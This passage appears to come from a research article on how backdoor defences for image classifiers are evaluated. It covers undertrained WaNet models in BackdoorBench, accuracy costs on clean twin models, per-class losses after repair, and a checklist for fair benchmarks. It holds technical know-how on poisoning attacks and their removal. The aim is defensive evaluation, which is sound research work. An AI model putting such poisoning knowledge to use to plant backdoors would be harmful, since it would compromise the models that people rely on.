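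A user who downloads an undertrained WaNet model would benefit from fine-tuning it, but that benefit would not show that removing the backdoor did the model no harm.

The schedule also changed how well attacks and defences worked. The WaNet backdoor reached an ASR of at least 90% in eight of 11 models with the supplied settings and in all 11 with the corrected ones. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 cases when the learning rate fell, but in only 15 of 33 when it didn't.

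### What each defence costs a clean model

Xu and colleagues ran eight defences on models with the BadNets backdoor and on matching models without it. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The Neural Cleanse figures cover only the eight of 11 seeds for which it removed the backdoor.

| Defence | Loss on the backdoored model | Loss on the clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
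| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Papers and leaderboards normally give only the first figure. Readers should not take it as the harm done by removing the backdoor, as they tend to, because SAU and I-BAU harmed the clean twins more than the backdoored models. ABL ruined most clean twins because it always isolates some images and unlearns them, even when the data contains almost no poison. Abad and colleagues saw no such damage when they ran ABL on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, and it is unclear why the results differ.

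Subtracting the twins' accuracy loss from the backdoored models' loss doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by removing a backdoor either. Averaged over the seven defences other than ABL, the backdoored models lost 2.34 points and the twins lost 1.98, a difference of 0.36. However, the backdoored models started 2.06 points below their twins, and including that gap raises the difference to 2.42 points. Xu and colleagues found no way to decide how much of the gap is due to removal, so they publish both figures and leave the leaderboard's accuracy column uncorrected.

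### How far the error spread

DER hides the problem because it counts any gain in clean accuracy as zero. When Xu and colleagues calculated DER for five defences from the leaderboard's figures, it reduced a gain to zero in 13 of 15 cases for the three undertrained attacks and in none of 25 cases for five normally trained attacks.

Xu and colleagues also read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench. In two of them, a claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy depended on the undertrained models. The TSBD paper reported an average accuracy of 91.70% after repair, above the 91.34% of the undefended models. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on clean twins of the WaNet models, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the supplied schedule and fell by 2.59 with the corrected one. CGD, a defence that uses CLIP to separate poisoned images from clean ones, showed a similar reversal, from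 a gain of 2.43 points to a loss of 0.41. Only one person classified the papers, so the count of two is less certain than the experimental results.

BackdoorBox doesn't have this fault. Its WaNet example trains for 200 passes and lowers the learning rate after passes 150 and 180. To test whether the same mistake would have the same effect there, Xu and colleagues cut training to 100 passes and kept the schedule. The clean twin's accuracy started 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning and NAD then appeared to raise it by 6.10 and 7.23 points. With the full 200 passes, they lowered it by 0.01 and 0.81 points. The problem can therefore occur in any toolbox if someone shortens training without adjusting the schedule.

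The rankings of defences against a single attack hardly changed. Every defence in a ranking starts from the same backdoored model, so a weak starting model shifts all their accuracy losses by the same amount. When Xu and colleagues corrected the WaNet schedule and reran all eight defences, three of 28 pairs changed places, and all three differences were too small to separate from random variation. The leaderboard is therefore still useful for finding which defence does best against WaNet, but it is much less reliable for comparing a defence's accuracy loss on WaNet with its loss on BadNets, or for averaging accuracy losses over many attacks.

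Not all of their predictions held. They expected each defence to return models to a fixed level of accuracy, but I-BAU didn't, and neither did fine-pruning on CIFAR-100. Most attacks failed at a 1% poisoning rate, so they discarded those runs. All the new experiments used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and a few convolutional networks.

### Losses hidden in the average

Overall clean accuracy can also hide serious damage to a few classes. Song and colleagues measured each class separately before and after repair, and defined the loss for class c as

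D_c = max(0, accuracy on c before − accuracy on c after)

One study tested six repair methods against BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. For each method, the researchers considered several versions of the repaired model, such as those from different stages of training, and kept those with an attack success rate of 10% or less. They chose the remaining version with the highest overall accuracy, and only then looked at the individual classes.

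D3's repair of the Input-Aware backdoor on CIFAR-100 looked excellent by the usual measures, with an ASR near zero and slightly higher overall accuracy. But in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so the repaired model classified about 25 fewer of that class's images correctly. This lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points, which small gains in other classes can offset. The 20 worst-affected classes lost about 11 points on average.

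ANP's repair of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100 lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points, but it lowered accuracy on the attacker's target class by 52 points. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method with usable results, however, the target class didn't have the largest loss in any repetition. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes, so a user can't know in advance which ones to check.

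Some of these losses may be due to chance. With 100 classes and 100 test images in each, the largest drop will look bad even if the repair is harmless on average. A loss of at least 24 points in all three repetitions is too large to be due to chance, but chance might explain a single loss of nine or ten points. Song and colleagues also used only one backdoored model for each setting and didn't repair clean models for comparison. Their figures show that repair can cause large losses in individual classes, but not how much of the damage comes from removing the backdoor.

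### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Check the attack first. Report its ASR and clean accuracy without any defence, and make sure that the learning rate actually falls during training. A defence can't demonstrate anything against an attack that never worked, and an undertrained model makes fine-tuning look free.

2. Run each defence on a clean model trained in the same way. Most users don't know whether their model has a backdoor, so they need to know what the defence costs if it doesn't. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, Abad and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 68.3% with NAD and 39.6% with I-BAU, compared with 79.9% without a defence.

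3. Repeat the whole experiment with several seeds, including the poisoning and the original training, and report the spread. Repeating only the defence misses the differences between one backdoored model and the next.

4. Use several poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues ran ABL against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, where it isolates 500 suspicious images. At a 5% rate none of the 500 was poisoned, and at 10% all of them were. An experiment at either rate alone would have given a completely misleading picture.

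5. Include a dataset with many classes and more than one kind of network. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer.

6. Test against Blended, a clean-label attack and an adaptive attack, as well as BadNets. Several attacks that leave similar traces add little, because a defence that can find one will probably find the others. An adaptive attack is necessary because a real attacker can read the paper that describes the defence.

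7. Give every defence the same number of clean images and state that number. In one set of experiments by Xu and colleagues, fine-pruning cost a clean model 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and 0.28 points with all of it.

8. Keep those clean images separate from the ones the attacker altered. Xu and colleagues found that their own code had given the defender the original versions of exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned. After they fixed this, the number of successful repairs fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48.

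9. Choose a defence's settings without using the real trigger, and give every method the same amount of tuning. BackdoorBench's version of ANP decides how much to prune by measuring the ASR on triggered test images, which a defender wouldn't have. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that a defender could follow, ANP's cost to a clean model rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

10. Report the ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy separately, and show gains in accuracy as well as losses. A combined score such as DER can hide both a weak starting model and triggered images that still get the wrong label.

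11. Report the largest loss in any class. A repaired traffic-sign model that often misreads one kind of sign may be unsafe even if its overall accuracy has improved.

12. Retrain repaired models briefly on a few poisoned images, because a low ASR can hide a dormant backdoor.

13. Measure time and memory on the same hardware, for clean models as well as backdoored ones. Some defences in Abad and colleagues' tests ran more slowly when there was no backdoor.

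Few research groups could do all this for every method. Abad and colleagues' successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time. They propose a public list of baseline results for researchers to reuse, which would save much work as long as someone checked the underlying models for faults like the one in BackdoorBench's schedules.

The clean control can require less compute than a full set of twins. Xu and colleagues found that a single independently trained clean model could replace a twin when evaluating fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, with average errors of 0.12 to 0.68 points. The errors were 1.58 to 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, so those defences need several clean models.
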